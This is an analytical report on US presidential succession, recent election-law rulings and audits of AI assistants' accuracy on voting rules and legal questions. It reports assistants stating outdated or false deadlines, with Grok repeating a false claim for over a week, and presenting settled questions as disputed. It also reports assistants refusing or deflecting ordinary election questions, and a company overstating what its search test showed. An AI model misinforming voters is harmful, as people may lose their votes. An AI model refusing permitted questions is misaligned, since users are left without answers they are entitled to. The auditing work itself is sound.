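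A vote for a dead candidate raises only the first objection. If Congress upheld it, nobody would have a majority and the House would have to choose a president. But the electors vote separately for vice president, so the running mate could still be vice president-elect. Under the 20th Amendment, that person would act as president until the House chose someone. If Congress counted the 300 votes, the running mate could claim the presidency outright, if someone who died before the electors voted can count as "President elect". Either way, the running mate would probably be in the White House on 20 January, but their position would be much less secure if the House could still choose someone else.

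The 20th Amendment provides that if the president-elect has died by the start of the term, the vice president-elect becomes president. It does not specify when a winning candidate becomes president-elect, which matters if the candidate dies between the electors' vote and Congress's count. Some commentators think a candidate becomes president-elect only when Congress announces the count. According to the Congressional Research Service, most scholars think it happens when the electors vote. The House committee that reported the amendment in 1932 took the same view: "the person becomes the President elect as soon as the votes are cast."

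The question remains open because a committee report is not law and no court has had to decide it. But the case for the vice president-elect is strong. Congress rejected the electoral votes for Greeley because he was already dead when the electors cast them, so that precedent does not count against it. Congress has not excluded an electoral vote since the late nineteenth century, although it debated objections in 1969, 2005 and 2021.

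Between the count and inauguration, there is no doubt about who is president-elect, and if that person dies, the vice president-elect becomes president at noon on 20 January. Brookings' *What happens if a presidential candidate cannot take office due to death* treats incapacity the same way, but the sentence it quotes from the Twentieth Amendment mentions only death. A president-elect in a coma would arguably fall under the amendment's next sentence, as having "failed to qualify". The vice president-elect would then act as president, and would have to step aside if the president-elect recovered.

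A running mate who became president in this way would serve a full term to which someone else had been elected, so under the two-year rule they could win only one presidential election afterwards.

Once the term begins at noon on 20 January, the 25th Amendment governs any vacancy in the presidency. The vice president becomes president and nominates a new vice president, whom both chambers of Congress must approve. The term begins at noon even if the incoming president has not yet sworn the oath. A popular story holds that Senator David Atchison was president for a day in 1849 because Zachary Taylor delayed his oath. Brownell (2022), in *The Executive Branch's Longstanding Embrace of Legislative Succession to the Presidency*, rejects the story, partly because Taylor's term began on schedule regardless of the oath.

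The rule for a sick president was much less clear before the 25th Amendment took effect in 1967. When William Henry Harrison died in 1841, John Tyler claimed the full office, not just its duties. Feerick explains in *Presidential Succession* that this precedent made later vice presidents unwilling to step in for a disabled president. Chester Arthur did not take charge while James Garfield lay dying in 1881, and neither did Thomas Marshall after Woodrow Wilson's stroke in 1919.

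### The Speaker's place in the line of succession

If there is neither a president nor a vice president, the next person in line depends on the year. From 1792 it was the president pro tempore of the Senate. In 1886 Congress removed legislators from the line and put the secretary of state first. In 1947 it put legislators back, with the Speaker of the House ahead of the president pro tempore.

Who takes over can also change temporarily when the House has no Speaker. Brownell notes that Senator Strom Thurmond, the president pro tempore, was briefly next after the vice president in January 1987, before the House chose a Speaker. The same thing happened for three weeks in October 2023, after the House removed Kevin McCarthy. It will happen again when the newly elected House meets in January 2027, though perhaps only for a few hours.

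All this assumes that the 1947 Act is constitutional. Amar and Amar (1995), in *Is the Presidential Succession Law Constitutional?*, give the fullest version of James Madison's objection, which is that the Constitution lets Congress choose only an "Officer" and a legislator is not one. They start by noting that the Constitution elsewhere distinguishes officers of the United States from members of Congress and forbids anyone to be both at once. An early draft of the succession clause said "Officer of the United States". A committee responsible for style shortened the phrase, and nothing suggests that the committee meant to change its meaning.

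Amar and Amar concede that their textual argument against including the Speaker in the line of succession is "not quite a slam dunk". Article I describes the Speaker as one of the House's officers, so it is plausible to read the Constitution as allowing the Speaker to be included. They respond that if any officer qualifies, Congress could also include a state governor, since the Constitution mentions officers of the states. That result would be odd, but it does not prove that the Speaker is excluded.

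Amar and Amar also describe a problem for any Speaker who tries to take over. A Speaker who kept the job while acting as president would violate the ban on members of Congress holding executive office, so the 1947 Act requires the Speaker to resign first. But Madison thought that only a serving officer could act as president, and a Speaker who has resigned is a private citizen. This argument depends on Madison's view, which the succession clause only weakly supports. The clause refers to "what Officer" shall act, and Amar and Amar take this to attach the power to an office rather than a person.

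Their more practical concern is impeachment. The House decides whether to impeach a president and the Senate holds the trial, so legislators in the line of succession can gain from a conviction. In 1868 there was no vice president, and Senator Benjamin Wade, the president pro tempore, stood to replace Andrew Johnson. Wade voted to convict and had apparently already picked a cabinet. Johnson survived by one vote. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker one for a court to strike it down, because the Constitution itself gives the Senate's presiding officer, the vice president, a similar interest. (It deals with that conflict by having the chief justice preside over a president's trial.)

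Two law professors replied in the same journal. John Manning argued that the evidence was too mixed to overturn Congress's choice. Steven Calabresi agreed with Amar and Amar about the Constitution's meaning but thought Congress and the president should settle the matter without the courts.

Calabresi has since changed his mind about the meaning. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump v. Anderson, Professor Akhil Reed Amar, and the Constitutionality of the Presidential Succession Act*, he puts most weight on the defenders' point about the Congress of 1792, adding that that Congress had heard Madison's objection and rejected it. He also counts 171 years in which legislators have been in the line of succession. Goldstein (2022) helps the defenders by noting that before the Constitutional Convention invented the vice presidency, it had planned for the president of the Senate to take over.

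Brownell shows that presidents' own staff have accepted the Speaker's place in the line of succession for decades. On the day Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, his deputy press secretary told reporters that the Speaker came after the vice president. Courts have also mentioned the arrangement with approval, but no ruling has depended on it. Amar and Amar probably have the better reading of the text alone, but judges often give weight to long practice in disputes between Congress and the president, so the Speaker would have a good chance of winning.

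The dispute is most likely to matter when the Speaker and the president belong to different parties. In May 2020, after White House staff caught Covid-19, commentators speculated that Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo might both claim to be acting president. If a user asks who comes after the vice president, an assistant can answer "the Speaker, under a 1947 law". If the user asks who would take over if the presidency and vice presidency were both vacant, the assistant should add that the secretary of state could challenge the Speaker's claim and that no court has ruled on the question.

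### Two questions that the Supreme Court closed

Calabresi also wrote because he feared that the Supreme Court would disqualify Trump under the Fourteenth Amendment's insurrection clause by calling the presidency an "office under the United States", and that this reading would stop a Speaker from filling it. This fear was probably exaggerated, because a Speaker who resigns first never holds both positions at once. The Court decided *Trump v. Anderson* on a different ground.

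Three courts ruled on the case in less than four months. On 17 November 2023, a Denver judge found that Trump had engaged in insurrection but kept him on Colorado's primary ballot because she thought the clause did not cover the presidency. On 19 December, the state's supreme court held that the clause did cover the presidency and ordered him off the ballot, but put the order on hold so that he could appeal. On 4 March 2024, the day before the primary, the US Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Trump's name was on the ballot throughout. An assistant relying only on the December ruling would have wrongly told Colorado voters that they could not vote for him.

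All nine justices agreed that states cannot enforce the clause against candidates for federal office, and five also held that such enforcement requires legislation from Congress. States can still apply the clause to their own offices, as a New Mexico court did in 2022 when it removed Couy Griffin, a county commissioner. The ruling therefore settled whether a state can keep Trump off the ballot under this clause, but left open whether the clause applies to him.

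The U.S. Supreme Court's decision on late-arriving mail ballots, *Watson v. Republican National Committee* (2026), was closer, but a 5–4 decision binds lower courts as firmly as a unanimous one. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depends on the meaning of "election". She reasoned that an election is the voters' choice of a candidate, and that they have made that choice once they have voted. Her best evidence is a federal law on military and overseas voters, which repeatedly refers to state deadlines for receiving ballots. Those references would make little sense if federal law already required every ballot to arrive by Election Day.

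The challengers relied mainly on history. States that let soldiers vote by mail during the Civil War required the ballots to arrive by Election Day, even though a later deadline would have helped the soldiers. Barrett answered that the states might have had their own reasons, such as fear of fraud, and that some states did count late ballots during the First World War. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent gave much more weight to the Civil War practice. An assistant can explain his view to someone who asks about the reasoning, but it should not suggest that the rule is still in doubt.

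The ruling lets states have a grace period for late ballots but does not require one. Smyth reports that Ohio had abolished its grace period because it expected the Court to rule the other way, and the decision did not bring it back. Illinois kept its 14-day period and cancelled a $300,000 advertising campaign that would have told voters about a change. The number of states affected depends on which ballots are included. Smyth counts 14 states with grace periods for ordinary mail ballots and another 15 with grace periods only for military and overseas voters. The total is close to the Court's figure of about 30 states that accept at least some late ballots.

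Congress could still change the answer, because the Court was only interpreting statutes. On the day of the ruling, Trump urged Congress to pass the SAVE America Act, which would end nearly all voting by mail, according to NBC Palm Springs. The challengers also argued that a voter's choice is not final on Election Day, because voters can sometimes recall a ballot from the post before it arrives. The Court held that this would not help them, because they had challenged only the late receipt of ballots. It did not decide whether a state must prevent such recalls, so another lawsuit could raise that question.

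### How an assistant should handle dates

A language model has the current date only if the developer's software supplies it, the user mentions it or a search returns it. Without it, a model may answer as if the date were near the end of its training data, which is probably why one of the models in Opper's test treated the 2024 election as still ahead. An assistant should therefore state the date it is assuming whenever the answer depends on it, so that the user can spot a mistake.

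It is often safest to state the condition in the answer. "Vance could be elected only once if he took over before noon on 20 January 2027 and finished the term, and twice if he took over later" is correct in December 2026 and will still be correct in February. "Vance could be elected only once if he took over now" is also correct in December, but it will mislead anyone who reads a saved copy after the cut-off. The first version is only a few words longer, and it removes any need to ask the user for a date.

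A clarifying question makes more sense when there are too many possible answers to list. If a user asks "Will my ballot count if it arrives on Friday?", the assistant needs to know the state and the election, because *Watson* concerns federal general elections and states set separate rules for primaries and local contests. When a user asks about the death of a winning candidate, the assistant can usually tell from the conversation whether the user means a real event. If the news has just broken, the assistant should check the date of death and answer only for the stage in which it falls. If the question is hypothetical, a short account of the four stages is more useful than a clarifying question.

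An assistant should also avoid asking for dates that don't affect the answer. For example, if a president dies in office, the vice president takes over at any point in the term.

When the law fixes the date of a change, the assistant can give that date. For example, the electors meet on 19 December 2028, and a different rule probably applies from then on. When the change depends on a court or legislature, the assistant can name the event to watch for. In May 2026, it could have told a Mississippi voter that the Supreme Court was considering the state's grace period for mail ballots and would probably rule by early July. It could also have advised the voter to mail any ballot early enough to arrive by Election Day, which would have been safe whichever side won.

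## How often do assistants misstate election rules, and why?

In two large audits from 2026, about one in eight answers to ordinary questions about voting contained a wrong or outdated rule. Published failure rates range from 0% to 90%, mostly because researchers asked different questions and counted different things as failures. The audits mainly cover voting procedure and lists of candidates, but some of the causes of error also apply to eligibility and succession.

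### Ten states in two languages

The most detailed audit is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. ISD put 200 questions to six assistants, once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 replies in mid-June. It tested the versions that free users got by default, with web search available: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini (3.5 Flash), Grok (4.3), Claude (Sonnet 4.6), DeepSeek (V4 Pro) and Meta AI (Muse Spark).

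ISD used a separate set of 20 questions for each of the ten states. Fifteen were questions a voter might ask, such as whether someone else can return their ballot or what happens if they forget their ID. The other five were leading questions that contained false or misleading claims about the state's elections. ISD chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were being challenged in court, so error rates are probably lower nationwide.

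For the ordinary questions, the researchers first wrote reference answers from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model then flagged possible mistakes in the replies, and seven analysts graded each reply as accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, or inaccurate. An incomplete reply was right on its main point, but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

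Of the answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate in about equal parts. Meta AI twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late. Several replies suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

de la Fuente and colleagues treat only the 12% as likely to mislead voters. That is probably too low, since their own definition of an incomplete answer is one that could cost somebody a vote. On the other hand, analysts also gave that grade to answers that left out something merely useful, and some of the outright errors were beside the point of the question. So up to 29% of the English answers could have done harm, but the real share was smaller.

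ChatGPT did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini at 84%, Grok at 66%, Claude at 64%, DeepSeek at 63% and Meta AI at 61%. Each figure is based on 150 answers, so the margin of error is up to about eight points either way. The bottom four are effectively tied, but the gap between them and the top two is too large to be chance. However, ISD asked each question only once per language, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time.

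Among the five assistants whose costs ISD could measure, accuracy rose with the price of an answer, from 1.7 cents for DeepSeek to 17.5 cents for ChatGPT. The data do not support the researchers' inference that voters who do not pay for a subscription are more likely to get bad guidance, because ChatGPT's results also came from the model that free users got.

All six assistants did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell by 16 points to 55% (one passage of the ISD study puts the gap at 14 points), and outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. ChatGPT lost only seven points, while DeepSeek fell to 40% and Meta AI to 38%.

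Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from incomplete answers. Spanish answers typically gave the main point but left out the deadline, the full list of accepted documents or the option of a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count once they confirm the voter is eligible. "Can I vote by mail?" got a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity does not explain the missing details. Some answers also confused polling places with county election offices because of literal translation.

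### False claims about elections

The assistants were much better at rejecting false claims than at explaining rules. When asked leading questions, they rejected the false claim in 91% of the English replies and 89% of the Spanish ones. They endorsed it in four of 300 English replies and seven of 300 Spanish ones. A language model graded the replies, and analysts who checked a 5% sample judged its grades 92% to 100% accurate. Because there were so few endorsements, a few grading errors could change their count but not the overall result.

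How well an assistant rejected false claims did not predict how well it answered questions about voting rules. Grok rejected every false claim, but a third of its English answers about voting rules were inadequate. Gemini was second best on the rules but took no clear position on 18% of the false claims. Meta AI took no clear position on 22% of them in English, and no other assistant exceeded 4%.

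The strong results are probably due to the amount of published fact-checking. Journalists have spent years examining claims about the 2020 election, and assistants handled those better than vaguer worries about noncitizen voting or "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots. Earlier models showed the same pattern. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) tested five models on 26 questions, and only one question got replies that every expert accepted as accurate. It came from a user who feared that the 2020 election had been stolen. These results are good evidence about questions that are legally settled but politically disputed, but weaker evidence about new or local rumours that nobody has checked. ISD also did not test what happens when a user argues back.

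Some of the ISD questions also make "rejection" a poor measure of quality. ISD asked two questions about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, and five of the six assistants failed to reject a claim on the subject. One question was based on the true premise that illegal harvesting happened in the state's 9th congressional district in 2018, which led officials to order a new election. The other was about how many more elections harvesting may have influenced undetected, which nobody can answer. A good reply to either has to accept part of the question and challenge the rest, and a grader looking for a firm rejection could easily mark such a reply as ambiguous.

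An unclear answer is a failure when the facts are clear. In the 2024 test, Claude presented a settled question as an even dispute, an error called false balance. It called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue" and did not mention that several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's win there.

### Other audits

In September and October 2025, researchers at States United collected 497 replies from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries on how to register to vote and when elections take place. About 8% of ChatGPT's replies and 7% of Google's contained a false claim. In a second round in early 2026, none of the 402 replies did.

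ChatGPT probably improved on these fairly easy questions. But the researchers graded omissions separately, and ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 89% of the time. Google also changed its format during the test, and from about 2 February it often showed a list of links instead of a written summary. All 79 replies the researchers collected through one of their test accounts took this form, so at least a fifth of the sample contained no sentence that could be wrong.

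*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the results of a much larger project, which followed the 63 closest races of the 2026 midterms. Dewey Digital, part of the consulting firm Dewey Square, ran the project for Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder wrote the summary. By late October, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and three of Google's. They took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which are closer to what people type than questions written by experts.

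The error rates come from a sample of the October answers. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% stated an outdated or wrong fact, close to ISD's 12% for English. The researchers judged that 5.9% of the voting logistics answers could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If all of those answers also contained errors, they made up somewhat less than half of the answers with errors. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

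For the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested whether six assistants could identify a voter's congressional district, which voters need to know before looking up candidates. They requested guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 responses. Forty-eight percent of the guides named no district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, or about 11% of all the guides. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each got more than one address in five wrong. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest mistakes, mainly because they usually left the district out.

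Some guides invented whole contests. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026, and Claude presented candidates for Wyoming's treasurer and schools superintendent as rivals for a seat in the US Senate. (A sample drawn from every county gives rural areas far more weight than their population, which may push the error rate either way. Small counties often lie within a single district, but less of the web describes them.)

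Forum AI, a startup that evaluates how AI models handle the news, reported the highest failure rate. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes how the company asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 questions on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects. AI judges, which the company had adjusted to agree with a panel of experts 86% of the time, graded the 12,542 replies. About 30% of the replies contained a factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 9%, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%.

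Chatbots gave inaccurate replies to nearly 36% of election questions overall in Forum AI's tests, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Forum AI also failed replies that leaned towards one party or relied on poor sources, and 90% of election replies failed for at least one of these three reasons.

All of these figures are better than those from January 2024. Angwin and colleagues had more than 40 election officials and other experts rate 130 replies, and a majority of the raters judged 51% of the replies inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 generated a false claim that Californians could vote by text message. Four of the five models gave Nevadans a registration deadline weeks before the election, though Nevada allows same-day registration. These results are only roughly comparable with those from 2026, because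 the questions differ and the older models answered without searching the web, but an improvement this large is probably real.

### Why the rates run from 0% to 90%

| Audit | Assistants and date | Questions | What counted as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | ChatGPT and Google, early 2026 | Dates, registration, mail voting and candidates, mostly in three states | A false claim | 0% |
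| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six assistants, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| Gardner | Seven products, October 2026 | Voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Six assistants, published October 2026 | Voter guides for single addresses | The wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
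| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six assistants, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | An outdated, inaccurate or incomplete answer | 29% |
| The Star | Four assistants, published May 2026 | Elections, as part of a test on news | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Six assistants, published October 2026 | Voter guides for single addresses | No district named | 48% |
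| Angwin and colleagues | Five models, January 2024 | Questions that voters might ask | Most experts called the answer inaccurate | 51% |
| Forum AI | Four assistants, published May 2026 | Elections, as part of a test on news | An error, a partisan lean or a poor source | 90% |

Reported error rates depend most on how a study defines failure. ISD's English rate rises from 12% to 29% when incomplete answers count. In the Washington Post's test, an assistant that named no district was unhelpful but had not misinformed anyone. News coverage did not separate incomplete answers from false ones. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported that assistants got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time, but that figure is the share of guides that left out the district.

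Forum AI's 90% figure is the least relevant to election rules, and it doesn't measure how likely an assistant is to get a deadline wrong. Across all subjects, about 30% of replies had a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a news outlet under a foreign government's control. Even if no reply failed more than one test, those rates add up to only about 70%, well short of 90%. Either the election replies did far worse than the rest on neutrality or sources, or the test of sources also counted other kinds of weak source.

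Error rates also depend on how hard the questions are. An assistant can answer "When is the general election?" from one line of almost any official page. What happens after a voter misses the deadline to change an address has several possible answers, depending on the case. States United asked mostly easy questions, and ISD looked for states with complicated rules.

The ranking of assistants varies less between tests than their error rates do. ChatGPT beat Claude by a wide margin in the ISD, Dewey and Forum AI tests, which used different questions and graders. This is decent evidence about the versions available in 2026, but companies replace their models every few months, so the ranking may not hold for later versions.

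In 2024, Meta called the test of Llama 2 "meaningless" because the researchers had used an API, a connection for software developers, rather than the product the public used. Google also warned that its API and its chatbot might behave differently. The objection is reasonable, because consumer products often contain instructions and links to official sites that the API lacks. It also applies to five of the six assistants in the ISD audit, but not to Meta AI, which ISD's analysts tested by hand in the public product and which still had the lowest English score.

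Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded to Forum AI's results by asking to review the underlying data and said it trains Claude to treat opposing views evenly. The request is fair for judgements of bias, but it does not address the finding on factual errors.

In their replies to the Washington Post, the companies mostly described remedies. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and stopped the assistant from making voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results, and Google said its systems check claims against trusted data. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan group that supplies official voting information. ISD cautions that its June results may not fully reflect those partnerships, but the Post still found serious errors in both companies' assistants when it tested them later.

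### Searches that did not happen

The ISD results suggest that assistants give less complete answers when they don't search the web. Only about a third of the replies that cited no source were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The most likely reason for a missing citation is that the assistant didn't search, though a missing citation doesn't prove this.

DeepSeek's mistakes seem to come from relying on old training data. It treated 2025 as the current election year in 36 replies and gave dates from 2024 on 15 occasions. One in five of its English answers was outdated, the highest rate of the six models.

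Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of how often Claude runs a search when asked about the US midterms. The test used over 200 questions in three wordings each, for a total of more than 600. Claude Opus 4.7 ran a search for 92% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The test did not check whether the search found the right page or whether the answer was correct, so it does not support the company's conclusion that users asking about the midterms consistently get up-to-date information.

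In the ISD audit, 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's English answers were outdated, inaccurate or incomplete. If the model searched as often in the audit as in Anthropic's test, failure to search could explain at most five of those 36 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because the questions were different and ISD used the API, but it suggests that most of the model's errors came after a search.

A search can also miss the relevant page. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports on a test of six assistants with 2,100 questions about the day's news. Many scored above 90% when the questions were multiple choice. More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right information, and fewer came from faulty reasoning from good sources.

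In the hour after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, most popular AI assistants seemed unaware of it, according to tests in NZ Herald (2024). ChatGPT said that he was still running, but had the right answer an hour later. Copilot and Gemini avoided many political questions and sent users to ordinary search. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more willing to answer questions about the midterms. This makes accuracy more important, because a refusal is unhelpful but cannot misstate a deadline.

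Grok made the best-known misstatement of an election rule that year. After Biden withdrew, it told users that the deadline to change the presidential ballot had already passed in nine states, including Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania. If so, Kamala Harris could not have replaced him on those ballots. But the deadlines had not passed, and the Democrats had not yet formally nominated anyone. Grok repeated the claim for more than a week. On 5 August the chief election officials of five states wrote to Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, and asked him to send users with election questions to an official source. Grok later began directing them to Vote.gov, a federal website.

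That case comes closest to the question of who may run. A user could have checked the answer in any of the nine states' election calendars, but it sounded plausible because a party does have to name its candidate by a certain date.

### Old pages and unreliable ones

When assistants make the same mistake, the cause is probably something they share, such as an old web page. The clearest example in the ISD audit is Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature. If officials cannot match the signature on a mail ballot to their records, the voter has a few days to confirm it. Five of the six assistants said the limit was five business days after Election Day, but for 2026 it was five calendar days. Voters who relied on that answer could have gone to the election office up to two days too late.

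The longer period comes from the permanent version of Arizona's law. A later act, HB 2785, replaced it for the 2024 to 2026 elections only. An assistant that found the permanent statute on the legislature's website could therefore have cited an official source and still been wrong. The results fit this explanation, because no assistant answered more than 70% of the Arizona questions fully and correctly, and the best was only 23 points ahead of the worst. The gap was 53 points in Ohio and 60 in North Carolina, which suggests that the assistants differed in how well they handled the same information in those states.

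The override is temporary, so the answer that was wrong in 2026 may be right in 2028, unless the legislature acts again. A model taught only to answer "five calendar days" would be wrong again if the override expired, so the assistant needs the years the rule applies to as well as the rule.

Pennsylvania voters must write a date on the outer envelope of a mail ballot, and officials used to reject ballots with a missing or wrong date. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that they could not throw out an otherwise valid ballot for that reason alone. Ten months later, ISD asked six assistants whether a voter would hear about a mistake on a mail ballot, and all six described the old rule in at least one language. For years, news stories and voter guides had warned that a ballot with a missing date would not count, and those pages remained available after the ruling.

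Minnesota requires mail voters to have a witness. Since 2024, any adult US citizen can be the witness, but assistants often wrote that it had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Across both languages, seven of the 12 replies about this rule were outdated or inaccurate.

These mistakes would have had different effects. Somebody who believed the Arizona answer could lose their vote by arriving two days late. The Minnesota answer could send voters looking for a witness they did not need, and some might give up. A Pennsylvanian who followed the old rule would write the date, which does no harm. But the old rule could harm someone who had already posted an undated ballot and concluded that it would not count. ISD graded all of these as the same kind of failure.

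Correcting a few notorious rules would not solve the problem either. The four worst questions in the audit, which include these three, each drew seven to nine outdated or inaccurate replies out of 12, but together they account for only about a ninth of all such replies in both languages. The rest were spread over many other questions.

The reference answers can go out of date as well. ISD collected its replies about two weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Watson*. The ruling left state deadlines alone, so it gave no reason to change the answers on when a ballot must arrive, but replies warning that the case was pending became obsolete. The Pennsylvania answer is more vulnerable to change, because it depends on an appeals court whose decisions the Supreme Court can review. Anyone who reuses ISD's questions should check the law again before grading.

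Some web pages were wrong when published, and assistants can repeat their errors, including errors that another assistant made. In the Washington Post's test, ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. It cited myvotega.com, which had the same mistake and labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner told Schaul and Duncan that he was "just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him. He has since fixed the error.

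Assistants can also pick up false information from respectable sources. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) describes how a firm, Wedgewood Polls, invented survey results that several major poll trackers, including the New York Times, picked up. The fake results appeared in assistants' answers about 15 races before the firm confessed on 20 October. This case involved polls rather than election law, but an assistant that repeats whatever the leading pages agree on would be just as vulnerable to a false ballot deadline.

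### Conditions that drop out

An assistant can also find the right rule but leave out the part that matters to the user. The ISD audit found an example in Utah, where voters must write four digits from an identification number on their mail ballot. In 2026, officials could still count a ballot without those digits by checking the signature.

When the researchers asked what happens if the digits are missing, ten of 12 replies explained the signature check. The same rule was relevant to three other questions about voting by mail, but only nine of the 36 replies to those questions mentioned the digits, and only four of the nine added that the signature could be used instead. The assistants could evidently find the exception, since most of them gave it when asked. Neither outdated pages nor a failure to search explains why they left it out of the other replies.

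Assistants also made mistakes about Ohio's rules. ISD asked whether someone who had missed the deadline to report a new address could still vote. The answer depends on where the person moved from and to, and on where they cast a provisional ballot. Seven of 12 replies were inaccurate or outdated. Many sent voters to the wrong polling place or overstated the consequences for a provisional ballot cast in the wrong location. Across all of ISD's questions, the answers about Ohio were the worst of the ten states, with 52% accurate and complete and 28% outdated or wrong.

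de la Fuente and colleagues describe the general problem as false certainty. The assistants often gave a firm answer to a question that depended on the user's circumstances, and did not mention that it could vary. Among the English answers, incomplete ones outnumbered outdated and inaccurate ones together, so better search alone would leave much of the problem in place. A longer answer is not the obvious cure either. In the 2024 test the inaccurate answers were longer on average than the accurate ones, and GPT-4 did well on polling places because it declined to list addresses and linked to official resources.

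Omitted conditions are probably the cause of error in these audits that is most relevant to constitutional questions. An outdated page is unlikely to mislead anyone about a third election, because the wording of the 22nd Amendment has not changed. But an assistant might explain the Succession Act's eligibility condition correctly when a user asks about it, and omit it when a user asks only who is next in line.

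## Do assistants give the same answer when an open legal question is asked differently?

An open question, such as whether a twice-elected president can return through the vice presidency, has no official answer to grade against, so researchers have checked whether a model gives the same answer each time. Often it does not. The answer may change because of random variation between runs, different wording, or pushback from the user, and only some of these changes are faults.

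### Asking the same question again

A language model picks each word from a range of likely ones, partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should nearly always give the same answer each time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that verdicts on hard legal questions still varied at zero. The researchers took 500 federal appeals decided two to one by three-judge panels. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. They then asked each model 20 times which party should win.

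Stability here is the share of a model's replies that give the more common answer, so a split of 14 to 6 is 70% stable. A model counts as unstable on a question if its stability is below 100%, so one differing reply in 20 is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o (November 2024) on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The o1 model, whose temperature users cannot lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it got, or 28%.

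Gemini was unstable on half the cases, but many of the unstable questions for Gemini and GPT-4o had a stability just under 100%, meaning the model gave the same answer almost every time. At 95% stability, two users who ask the same question get opposite answers about 10% of the time. At 70% stability, this happens 42% of the time.

A model's inconsistency is also a poor sign of whether a legal question is open. Judges had disagreed on all 500 cases, but all three models gave inconsistent answers on only 24 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. Claude, the most consistent model, agreed with the court only 53% of the time. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same considerations differently, for example on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary. A user who sees only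 one such answer gets a competent argument for one side and no indication that another run might favour the other.

Agreement between models can mislead too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 models with the people who grade Thai bar exam essays. On points where the regulations were silent and the examiners split, no model gave the minority's reading. Someone who asked several assistants an open question and got the same answer from each could easily conclude that the law was settled.

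Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, ran each prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo because they regard the variation in replies as better evidence than a single best reply. Kevin Newsom, a federal judge who has consulted chatbots about the meaning of legal terms, wrote that the variation "initially spooked" him but that he came to find it unremarkable, according to Techdirt. Variation may be acceptable for a researcher who collects 100 replies, but most users see only one.

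The closest repeat on newer models is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. With only the facts and the legal question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 95% to 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 89% to 93%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89% to 92%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. The figures are averages, so they do not show whether models have become steadier since 2024. For example, a model would average 97% if it gave each answer half the time on one question and never varied on the other 14.

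### Changing the wording

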